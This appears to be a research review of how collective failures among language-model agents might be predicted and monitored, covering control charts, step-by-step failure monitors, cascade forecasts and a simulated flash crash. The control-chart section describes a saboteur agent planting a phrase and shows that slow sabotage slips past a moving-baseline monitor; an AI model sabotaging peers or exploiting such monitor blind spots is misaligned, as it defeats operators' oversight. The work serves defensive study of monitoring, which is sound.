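The earlier the causes of a failure appear, the more warning is possible. Tang, Mei and colleagues studied this timing in simulations of an economy, a financial market and a social network, each with 10 or 20 language-model agents (*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). They took runs in which a measure of risk crossed a danger threshold and replayed each one many times, replacing different sets of actions with safe ones. They then calculated how much each action had contributed to the final risk using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors.

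The table shows how long before the event the agents' actions had built up 90 per cent of the risk needed to cross the threshold. The ranges cover the averages for five language models.

| Simulation | Extreme event | Share of the run still to come | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Very unpredictable inflation | 46–79% | 16–27 |
| Financial market | Very unpredictable prices | 3–22% | 1–6 |
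| Social network | Strongly divided opinions | 0–2% | Less than 1 |

A warning can come well before failure in the economy, but there is almost no time for one in the social network. A monitor that works well in one kind of population could therefore be useless in another, even if the agents in both use the same language model.

The attributions seem to mean something. With GPT-4o mini in the economy, replacing the ten actions with the highest scores cut the final risk by 45 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for ten random actions. (With another model, Qwen-Plus, the cut was only 1 per cent.)

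However, an early cause of an extreme event doesn't necessarily provide early warning of it. Tang and colleagues describe the risk in the economy as dormant, and they found it by replaying the run with different actions, which nobody can do with a live system whose future is unknown. They also analysed only runs that ended in an extreme event, five for each combination of model and simulation, so similar early actions may be just as common in runs without one.

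### Control charts for groups of agents

A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts it to groups of language-model agents. In the paper's main simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o mini share knowledge about 50 questions. Forty have fixed answers, and the answers to the other ten change from time to time, as a weather report does. Each agent starts with the answers to a fifth of the questions and learns the rest by asking the other agents.

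To plot the group on a chart, the researchers have to reduce hundreds of written answers to one number per step:

1. At every step, they put the same questions to each agent. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. They measure how much the answers differ between every pair of agents, and between each agent's earlier and later answers. They then place every agent at every step on a line, so that the distances along the line match these differences as closely as possible.
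3. They compare the positions of the whole group at every pair of steps, and place the steps themselves on a second line in the same way.

The position of a step on the second line, S, describes the state of the group at that time. The chart compares it with the mean m and standard deviation s of S over the previous 200 steps, and raises an alarm when

|S − m| > k·s

A lower k makes the chart more sensitive. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, k = 3 would produce about three false alarms in every 1,000 steps.

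The baseline has to move because healthy agents change too. When Helm and colleagues used steps 100 to 300 as a permanent baseline, the group drifted out of range as the agents learned new answers, which caused repeated false alarms. With the moving baseline, the group mostly stayed within its limits.

They then tested whether the chart could detect a saboteur. From step 400, one agent answered some of the other agents' questions with a planted phrase, and the share of these answers gradually rose to 75 per cent. The researchers simulated 100 runs with a fast increase, 100 with a slow one and 100 with no saboteur. To save money, they replaced the language model in these runs with a simple rule that imitates how the agents look up and pass on answers.

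When the change took 100 steps, alarms became much more common than in healthy runs at all three sensitivities tested. When it took 800 steps, the least sensitive chart raised hardly more alarms than in healthy runs. The baseline is the group's average over the previous 200 steps, so it moves along with a gradual change. If the change is steady, the final gap between the group and its baseline is about three-quarters of the total shift when the change takes 100 steps, but only about an eighth when it takes 800.

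In larger simulations, each with 30 sabotaged runs and 30 matching healthy ones, the chart detected slow sabotage poorly. With 50 questions in circulation, a single saboteur got its phrase into the memory of every other agent, but in networks of 1,000 agents or more the alarm rate was only 1.4 to 1.8 times that of healthy runs. Even if half of all networks contained a saboteur, only about 60 per cent of alarms would come from them. In one configuration with 500 questions and 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents, the phrase reached 57 per cent of the other agents, yet the chart raised fewer alarms than in the healthy runs.

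The control chart detects change rather than predicting failure. Its alarms come after the saboteur has started, and in the fastest attack the other agents' accuracy also fell sharply. An alarm could still provide lead time if the wrong answers took a while to cause damage, which the experiments don't measure. For example, a false price might spread among purchasing agents for a day before any of them placed an order.

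The chart also has look-ahead bias. Helm and colleagues place all the steps on the line together, so the position of step 410 depends partly on answers that the agents gave hundreds of steps later. They acknowledge this and propose setting the line in advance with data from a reference period. Their results show that a group's answers contain traces of a sudden change, but not how well a live chart would detect one.

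### Judging a small team step by step

Another approach is to read the agents' work as they produce it. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to do this for teams of a few agents, such as one that writes code and another that tests it. After each step, the model reads only what the team has done so far, then either lets the team continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step and the agent at fault.

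The monitor looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction could have made a failed run succeed. In one run, a search agent returned the wrong town, Horwich instead of Bolton, and the manager agent passed it on as the final answer. The monitor correctly traced the error to the search agent but placed it at step 5 instead of step 3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger comparison model, raised no alarm.

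The data consist of 1,158 safe runs and 1,114 failed runs on mathematics, programming and research tasks. The researchers set aside 332 of these 2,272 runs for testing. Their main score, Exact-F1, combines the share of failed runs in which the monitor identifies the exact step with the share of its alarms that identify it. The monitor scored 66 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the other models, and 21 per cent for the same small model before training.

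The difference in false alarms matters more in practice. The trained monitor raised an alarm in 2.4 per cent of safe runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43 per cent. The published scores imply that the trained monitor raised an alarm in about three-quarters of failed runs, though not always at the right step. If 50 out of 1,000 runs failed, the trained monitor would raise alarms in about 38 of the failed runs and 23 of the safe ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise alarms in about 410 of the safe ones.

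This is the best-tested warning system described here, because it uses only past steps and its test included healthy runs. But the test was probably easier than real use. The researchers created at least 580 of the failures, including all those in programming, by inserting errors into successful runs. The monitor's Exact-F1 was 79 per cent in programming but only 49 per cent on the research tasks, where most failures had occurred naturally. The healthy runs were also unusually clean, because the researchers had removed any that contained a failed tool call or a step that strayed from its goal. Harmless errors like these could well set off false alarms in ordinary work.

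The researchers also tested the monitor on Who&When, an outside collection of 127 failed runs. It found the exact step 58 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for GPT-4.1. The two percentages must be based on different numbers of runs, because no single total up to 127 produces both sets of published scores. Each percentage probably covers only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, a monitor could score well while missing many failures. Who&When contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

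Zhang, Zhu and colleagues train the monitor to raise its alarm when the error happens, not before. The alarm can still warn of the final failure, because errors occur throughout the runs, which average 11.5 steps. An operator would often have several steps left to stop the team or correct the mistake.

The method works only if some step was faulty, and the fastest traders in the 2010 flash crash may not have made a faulty one. Step-by-step monitoring also requires reading everything every agent writes, whereas a population statistic requires only a few numbers from each.

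*Dream2Discern* (2026), which shares authors with *AgentForesight*, sets its monitor the harder task of forecasting the outcome. After every step, the monitor predicts whether the team will eventually fail, without access to the later steps or the length of the run. Training treats every step of a failed run as an example of failure, including those before anything has gone wrong.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), a study of single agents that use websites, avoids that by treating the steps before the first uncorrected critical error as valid. The two approaches count different things as warnings. A monitor that correctly predicts failure before any mistake has happened must be using something other than the mistake, which may just be the difficulty of the task.

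### Run length and task difficulty

One developer's informal experiment shows that a warning signal can measure the wrong thing. In *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*, a 2026 post on the programming site DEV Community, JEONSEWON expected teams of agents to produce less and less new information before they fail. The developer measured how much each step's text differed from earlier text and how quickly this novelty declined. Before looking at any results, JEONSEWON wrote down the signals, how the data would be divided, and the standard for success, an AUC of at least 0.80.

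The AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The developer had scored each run by its highest reading, and this score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with run length. Longer runs have more chances to produce a high reading. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent in a 10-step run and 92 per cent in a 50-step run.

The flaw didn't produce a false success in this experiment, but it easily could have. Suppose that, in the example above, successful runs last 10 steps and failed runs continue to the limit of 50. Checking whether a run ever had a high reading would then give an AUC of 0.76, even though the readings contain no information about failure. VPIN's dependence on trading speed was a similar problem.

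JEONSEWON then used the average reading instead of the highest, and recorded this change before seeing the new result. The correlation with length fell to −0.27 and the AUC to 0.42. Novelty declined slightly more in successful runs than in failed ones. The developer's explanation is that a team also stops producing new information when it is finishing its work, so the signal can't distinguish it from a team that is stuck.

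This is weak evidence against warning signals in general, because a language model judged which runs had failed, and it disagreed with human judges in about a third of the cases both had labelled. The developer also couldn't properly test a second signal, meant to detect agents stuck in loops, because only one of the seven software frameworks in the data recorded which agent messaged which. But the experiment shows that a plausible signal can point in the wrong direction. The developer now thinks it would be better to check whether a step repeats information the team already has, which would at least detect wasted work.

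*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses a related confusion, between a task being hard and a particular run going wrong. It cites a predictor that estimates whether an agent will succeed from fixed properties of the task, before the agent starts. On a standard set of software problems, this predictor reaches an AUC of 0.841, within the range reported for systems that monitor the agent closely. A monitor with an AUC of 0.84 may therefore have learned only which tasks are hard. That is useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but not for detecting whether a particular run has started to go wrong.

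When *AgentForesight* inserts an error, the successful original and the failed copy are attempts at the same task, so a monitor can't tell them apart by difficulty. Difficulty could help it identify the natural failures, because agents probably fail more often on harder tasks. An operator could get both realistic failures and a fair comparison by running each task many times and comparing only runs of the same task that have reached the same step. If a signal still separates the runs that later fail from those that succeed, neither task difficulty nor run length can explain it.

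## Predicting cascades by measuring single agents first

The indicators so far all require someone to watch a population and wait for a signal. Operators of language-model agents can also test a single agent before deploying the population. They can put the agent in the same situation 200 times with no memory of previous attempts, which is impossible with a human trader. These repeated queries measure the agent's *response function*, the probability that it acts given what it sees others doing. Researchers can then use the response function to try to calculate when a population of such agents will tip into a cascade.

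### From one agent's answers to a forecast

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tests this approach on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open language model. A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing a political post, such as "Migration must be stopped." Each time more of an agent's contacts share the post, the agent receives a prompt with the new count and answers whether it will share the post too. The cascade ends when no new agent shares the post.

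To predict these cascades, the researchers put the same question to single agents outside any network. For each post and each combination of m sharing contacts out of k, they sent the prompt 200 times and recorded the proportion of YES answers, f(m, k). Agents had up to 155 contacts, so this took about two million queries per post.

An agent gets another chance to share each time the count rises. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

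F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

If the agent says yes 10 per cent of the time with one sharing contact, 20 per cent with two and 30 per cent with three, it has a 50 per cent chance of having shared by the third.

The next step uses mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with typical ones. Let q be the probability that a typical contact ends up sharing. It may be one of the initial sharers, who make up a fraction ρ of the population, or it may share because its own contacts did. So q must satisfy

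q = ρ + (1 − ρ) A(q)

where A(q) is the average of F when each of the contact's other contacts shares with probability q. The cascade stops at the smallest q that solves the equation.

An example shows how a tipping point arises. Suppose every agent has five contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. If 4 per cent of agents share at the start, the theory predicts that 7 per cent will have shared by the end. Starting with 5 per cent gives 12 per cent, but starting with 6 per cent gives the whole population, because the equation no longer has a low solution.

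Baumann and Starnini compared their predictions with full simulations that queried the language model for every decision. They used three kinds of network and four posts, usually running 100 cascades at each of 12 starting fractions of sharers. The predictions were close, including the starting fraction at which cascades took off. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

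### Why the number of contacts matters

When 20 per cent of its contacts had shared a post, an agent with 10 contacts shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, while an agent with 100 contacts shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The table shows how many contacts had to share a post before a typical agent was more likely than not to share it too.

| Contacts | Proportion that had to share | Approximate number |
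|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The agents therefore followed neither a fixed proportion nor a fixed number, although standard models of cascades usually assume one or the other.

Earlier forecasts for language-model populations mostly gave every agent the same response function. Baumann and Starnini tested this simplification by averaging their measured response curves over the different numbers of contacts agents had in the network. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, the average curve predicted that almost any initial group of sharers would set off a very large cascade. With the full response function, the predicted tipping point was 4 to 13 per cent of the population.

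Part of this error arises because the average gave every number of contacts equal weight. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 per cent of the population but carried 94 per cent of the weight. With more sensible weights, the predicted cascade size was still off by an average of at least 3 percentage points for every post and network. But for the post about the police, the average curve came closer to the full simulations on two of the three networks.

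The average curve's errors go in both directions, so no single correction would fix it. On a sparse network, it failed to predict a large cascade in which a post supporting gun ownership spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent. Agents with three contacts shared this post 82 per cent of the time when only one contact had shared it, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other posts. The gun post therefore nearly met Watts's condition for a tiny seed to cause a large cascade.

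These agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers, so f(m, k) describes their behaviour completely. The close match between forecast and simulation therefore mainly supports the approximations of mean-field theory, and only for one small model, one prompt and four posts. Deployed agents may remember earlier exchanges, read each other's arguments and know who wrote them, so a forecaster would have to measure how they respond to all of this. As with the branching ratio, forecasts are also least reliable close to the tipping point.

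Mistral 7B responded very differently to another prompt. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of it on a grid, gave each one the yes-or-no states of its four neighbours and asked which state it would like. The agents soon agreed almost completely on "yes", which looks like a cascade. De Nobili then used the records of individual updates to fit the formula

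log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Js)

Here s is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, J measures the neighbours' influence, and h measures the agent's own bias. At one setting, h was about 1.3 and J was about 0.1 to 0.2. If J is 0.15, an agent surrounded by four "no" neighbours still answers "yes" about 80 per cent of the time. The agents agreed mostly because they shared a bias, rather than because they influenced each other.

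A response function is therefore specific to a model and prompt, and an operator who rewrites the prompt has to measure the function again. But it can be used to distinguish agents copying each other from agents reacting to the same thing, which is very hard to do with the trading records of 2010.

### Group size

Group size can determine whether agents agree at all. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents the current opinions of everyone in their group and asked them to choose between two options, with no reason to favour either. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

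P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the first option's lead, from −1 to 1, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If 60 per cent of the group favours the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses it 55 per cent of the time when β is 0.5, and 77 per cent of the time when β is 3.

For most models, β fell as groups grew, so groups above a certain size would practically never agree. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers found no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. More capable models generally had higher limits, so today's models may be able to agree in far larger groups.

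In a different setting, larger groups became more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that meet in random pairs, each say one of two words, and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 possible memories. The researchers extracted the language model's probability of saying each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large populations without querying the model again.

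When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The size above which one word always won ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". (In two cases, large Llama populations often failed to agree on either word.)

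A single agent's first answer is a poor predictor of the answer a group will settle on. Llama agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but in groups of six or more they tended to settle on "gay". A company that tested five such agents together could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how fifty would behave. The shift comes from how the agents respond to their accumulated memories, which a test of first answers can't measure.

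Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same simulated agents on networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the network made no difference to which word usually won. But it strongly affected how easily a minority could overturn an established word by always repeating the other one. On the network with the most unequal connections, the minority typically had to be 35 per cent of the population if its members were the least-connected agents, 16 per cent if they were chosen at random and only 3 per cent if they were the best-connected. A forecast that treats all agents as equally connected can therefore make a population look safer than it is.

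### Prone to a cascade, but which way?

In Flint's large populations, the agents' common tendencies outweigh chance. Chance can matter much more when every agent sees a running total of earlier choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 48 newly written songs and 13 language models. Each agent in turn picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, the researchers ran 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents that could see how many recommendations each song already had. Half of these worlds also listed the most popular songs first.

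A song's share of recommendations varied much more between these worlds than between groups of agents that saw no totals. Average recommendations also moved away from the agents' independent judgements, about four times as far as in a well-known experiment with people when popular songs came first, and nine times as far when the order was random. The comparison is rough because the people listened to songs and downloaded them. In the human cascades, popularity moved closer to independent judgement in 15 of 16 worlds, but the language-model cascades showed no consistent correction.

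In Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, the outcome can be unpredictable even when every agent's response function is known exactly. Suppose two songs start with one recommendation each, and each new agent recommends a song with probability equal to that song's current share of recommendations. Either song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Adding more agents doesn't average out the early luck, because later agents' choices depend on the shares it produced.

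The forecast improves quickly once some agents have acted. Before any agent has chosen, the expected final share is 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If the two songs are level after 30 agents, the standard deviation falls to 9 points. Hashemi and colleagues similarly found that a song's share among the first 30 agents, about 4 per cent of a world, predicted its later popularity better than its independent appeal did. This was true of all 13 models when popular songs came first, and of 12 when the order was random. Observing early choices can therefore provide information that measuring single agents cannot.

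More capable models were less prone to these cascades. When popular songs were listed first, outcomes were slightly more predictable for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people. The problem may therefore shrink on simple tasks like this one as models improve, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that it could grow if agents can argue with each other or have incentives to conform.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that discussed a mathematical or political question for eight rounds. They fitted a response function to the agents' changes of opinion and sorted the groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. From the initial opinions, the fitted model predicted how common each type would be, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics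 and 5 for politics. But when the researchers reran a group with the same agents, question and network, it often ended up as a different type, so even a perfect response function could not reliably predict the outcome for such a group.

The same thing can happen with a more capable model. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports a pre-registered test in which 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position, the target, paid a bonus, and a competing reward was highest at another position. Agents also earned a little extra for staying near each other. A mean-field formula predicted that the agents' average distance from the target would change gradually with the bonus and the competing reward.

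Instead, the agents always bunched together. When the bonus was larger than the competing reward, all 20 agents sat exactly on the target in every run. With a bonus of 6 and a competing reward of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended at or near the competing position, and one ended almost on the target. The eight runs had identical conditions, so only random variation in the agents' answers can explain the difference.

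The verdict on the formula itself was "cannot answer", because it assumes that agents stay spread out, and they didn't in any of the 72 runs. Qian tested only nine combinations of payments on one model, so the results don't show exactly how sharp the switch is. They still suggest that critical slowing down may be hard to detect. In the safe settings, where the bonus was at least twice the competing reward, the agents' positions didn't vary at all, so there were no fluctuations to measure, though some might appear closer to the boundary. Comparing the two payments indicated the danger better than watching the agents would have.

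### A fake headline in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena used language models' measured responses to study flash crashes. As in the altered-tweet test, they asked the models to trade a holding of shares. They tested three models and sometimes added an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold when they saw the report, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had fallen 6 per cent and its holding was already losing money.

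The researchers then built a market for a single share worth $100 and filled it with agents that followed these measured probabilities. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes. Other traders buy when the price drops below $100, and they buy more the further it falls. Ten minutes into the hour, the fake report appears. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash, meaning a fall of at least 5 per cent, this often:

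| Number of agents | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 | 100% |

The number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to market depth in markets up to ten times deeper. It also depended on how closely the orders bunched together. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. When agents took anywhere from one to ten minutes to decide, 400 agents caused a crash in 13 per cent of runs and 600 did so in 97 per cent.

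To check the method, Wang and Saxena replaced the measured probabilities with live queries to Luna for the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the measured probabilities. The test is small but valuable, because the live agents were reacting to prices that their own sales had already moved.

Agents that sell into a falling market can also deepen a crash that starts elsewhere. A large outside seller, similar to the one in 2010, lowered the price by 9.2 per cent in a market without agents and by 17.3 per cent in one with 400 DeepSeek agents. A smaller sale, which lowered the price by 2.6 per cent without agents, led to a crash in 94 per cent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents.

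Those forecasts are based on only nine answers per market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled the answers, the estimate of 17.3 per cent stayed between about 16 and 18 per cent, but the estimate of 94 per cent ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. The second forecast is so uncertain because 300 agents are close to the tipping point for the smaller sale.

### Could prices have given a warning?

No price statistic could have predicted when the headline would arrive, because the researchers chose its timing independently of the price. With Luna agents, prices also could not have shown that the market was fragile. These agents don't trade without news, so prices in the first ten minutes are the same with 400 agents as with none. Variance, autocorrelation, VPIN and the branching ratio would therefore be the same whether the market was about to crash or would barely react. DeepSeek and Gemini agents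 do trade in calm periods, so their markets' prices might contain signs of fragility, though Wang and Saxena didn't look for any.

Prices were also slow to react after the headline. In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at about $100 for four minutes while the agents were deciding, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. Monitoring the agents' decisions before they reached the market might have given a few minutes' warning that prices alone would not have given.

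### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that operate outside the language model. The first ignores a headline until a second source confirms it. The second caps each agent's holding and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. The third, a fast halt, freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. The table shows the average maximum fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

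| Safeguard | Fake headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source helps only against false news, and only if the check is reliable. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88 per cent of runs.

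The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what happens when an agent reaches it. When the rule sold an agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss instead of stopping the agent from trading, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price falling by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, much as chains of stop orders can in real markets.

The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. It starts only if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5 per cent above or below its average over the previous five minutes. The agents sold over several minutes, so the average and the band fell along with the price. Helm and colleagues' control chart missed slow sabotage for the same reason.

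In calm markets, the fast halt stopped trading needlessly about 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Raising the threshold from three to five times normal variation reduced this to 0.2 and 1.5 times an hour. At the higher threshold, the halt combined with the holding and loss limits still prevented nearly all of the extra damage. Like the circuit breaker of 2010, the halt works without a forecast because many of the agents' orders have not yet arrived when it starts.

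## What monitors of deployed AI agents can see and act on

Wang and Saxena could read every decision in their simulated market because they had built it. The exchange had a similar advantage in 2010 because it recorded every E-mini trade by account. But when AI agents work for different firms, their records are in many separate places, and often nobody can combine them.

### Who can see the whole population

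In a framework funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, sort deployments by who governs the agents. This largely determines who could compute an aggregate statistic:

| Setting | Who could compute the statistic | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Little, if it logs messages and actions |
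| Several organisations share a platform with agreed rules | The platform's operator | The agents' models, instructions and internal records, unless the rules require firms to share them |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody at present | Most interactions, and often who owns an agent |

One of their examples shows what a single firm can miss. An energy retailer cuts its price slightly, and the shopping agents of thousands of households switch to it at once. The retailer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest retailer, which does the same. Each retailer sees only a surge of customers followed by a mass departure, but someone with data from all of them would see the same customers moving repeatedly from one retailer to another.

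Reid and colleagues propose that firms on a shared platform give their monitoring data to its operator and sign their own records so that any alteration can be detected. The operator could then look for synchronised price changes or sudden shifts in demand. A signed record may still be false, because the signature shows only that the firm stands by it.

On the open internet, even counting the agents is difficult. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. That is roughly 90 agents per person, so a few people may be running what looks like a large crowd.

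The framework is based on published research and conversations with industry, and includes no tests of monitoring systems. Reid and colleagues also found that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose, which means many of the populations they worry about don't exist yet.

### What a count of tools shows

An agent can act only through its tools, such as programs that send email or make payments. Developers publish many of these tools openly, so outsiders can count them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to tools.

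Stein sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read data, analyse it or change something. Download figures were available for about 42,500 tools, and the share of use going to tools that change things rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the period. Software development accounted for 90 per cent of downloads. Most of the tools that change things supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

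These figures can show what agents will soon be able to do. A developer published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein also tracked payment and trading tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

But Stein couldn't see whether or how often anyone used a tool after downloading it, and the data don't include private tools. A regulator could learn from download counts that agents are gaining access to bank accounts, but not that they are about to withdraw money all at once. Stein describes such "agent bank runs" as a possibility and says that these structural risks are still mostly theoretical.

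### Vulnerability and timing

Tool counts are an indicator of *vulnerability*, meaning how much damage a shock could do. An indicator of *timing* should change shortly before the failure itself. The two call for different data and different responses:

| | Vulnerability | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Shared models, shared data feeds, concentration in a few firms, correlated decisions | Variance, order flow imbalance, message rates |
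| Usual speed of change | Weeks or months | Seconds to hours |
| Data needed | Surveys, supplier contracts, tests of agents | Live records of what agents do |
| Typical response | Add a second model or data source, limit what each agent can do | Slow or pause the agents |

In Wang and Saxena's market with GPT-5.6 Luna agents, no price-based timing indicator could have warned of the crash. The number of agents relative to market depth would have shown that a crash was possible, but it would have shown this for as long as the agents were there, so nobody could have used it to decide when to halt trading.

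The division is approximate. Correlation between agents' decisions may be low for months and then rise within minutes when they all react to the same news, so a measurement from a calm week could understate the vulnerability.

### How many independent agents are there?

The size of a population can be a misleading guide to how varied its decisions are. Suppose each of N agents makes errors with variance s², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then s²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. For independent agents, it would be s² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

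N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents with a correlation of 0.68, this is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Averaging their answers removes only as much error as averaging 1.4 independent answers would. The table shows what happens as the population grows:

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
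| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For a panel of language models with pairwise correlation ρ, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives an upper limit of 1/ρ on the effective number of independent models. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between two agents, but it makes a thousand agents equivalent to 91 independent ones.

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer to choose between. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. One agent alone scored 70 per cent, and a simulated market where copies of Llama bet on the answers scored between 66 and 70 per cent, whether it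 had 5 agents or 40.

Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. In a separate test, giving agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Begin and colleagues recommend monitoring the effective number as a sign of a prediction market's health.

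They acknowledge that their questions may exaggerate the problem, because a popular misconception can lead everyone to make the same mistake. The agents also weren't forecasting future events. Still, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, judging how pairs of sentences relate. Its nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of five already provided 90 per cent of that.

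*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) examined live recommendations on 24 large American-listed stocks from February to November 2026. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave a daily view without seeing the others'. When each model said either "buy" or "sell", all three chose "buy" about 97 per cent of the time in calm markets and 96 per cent after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to only about 1.03 independent ones.

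That number is less surprising than it looks, because three models that always recommend "buy" will always be right or wrong together, whatever reasoning they used. Zhang also left out "hold" recommendations, so a day when one model recommended "hold" didn't count as a disagreement. But the result is a useful warning to a firm that thinks it has spread its risk by using three suppliers.

For cascades, correlated actions matter more than correlated errors. Agents that all sell on accurate bad news can crash a market even though none of them has made a mistake. Suppose each of 400 agents has a 5 per cent chance of selling in a given hour. On average 20 sell, whatever the correlation between their decisions. If they decide independently, the standard deviation is about 4, so an hour with 40 sellers would be very rare. If the correlation is 0.40, the standard deviation is about 55, and an hour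 with 100 or more sellers is quite likely to occur within a few days. A monitor that tracks only the average would miss this difference.

An authority could measure this correlation without knowing which models firms use, by giving every firm's agents the same invented market situations and comparing what they do. The result would depend on the situations chosen, so the test would need to include stressful ones.

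### Setting the threshold for an alarm

Once an operator has an indicator, someone has to decide what reading should trigger action. Let p be the probability that a failure follows the alarm, M the loss from a failure, r the share of that loss that an intervention prevents, and C the cost of intervening, which is also the cost of a false alarm. Acting makes sense when the expected saving is larger than the cost, prM > C, or

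p > C / (rM)

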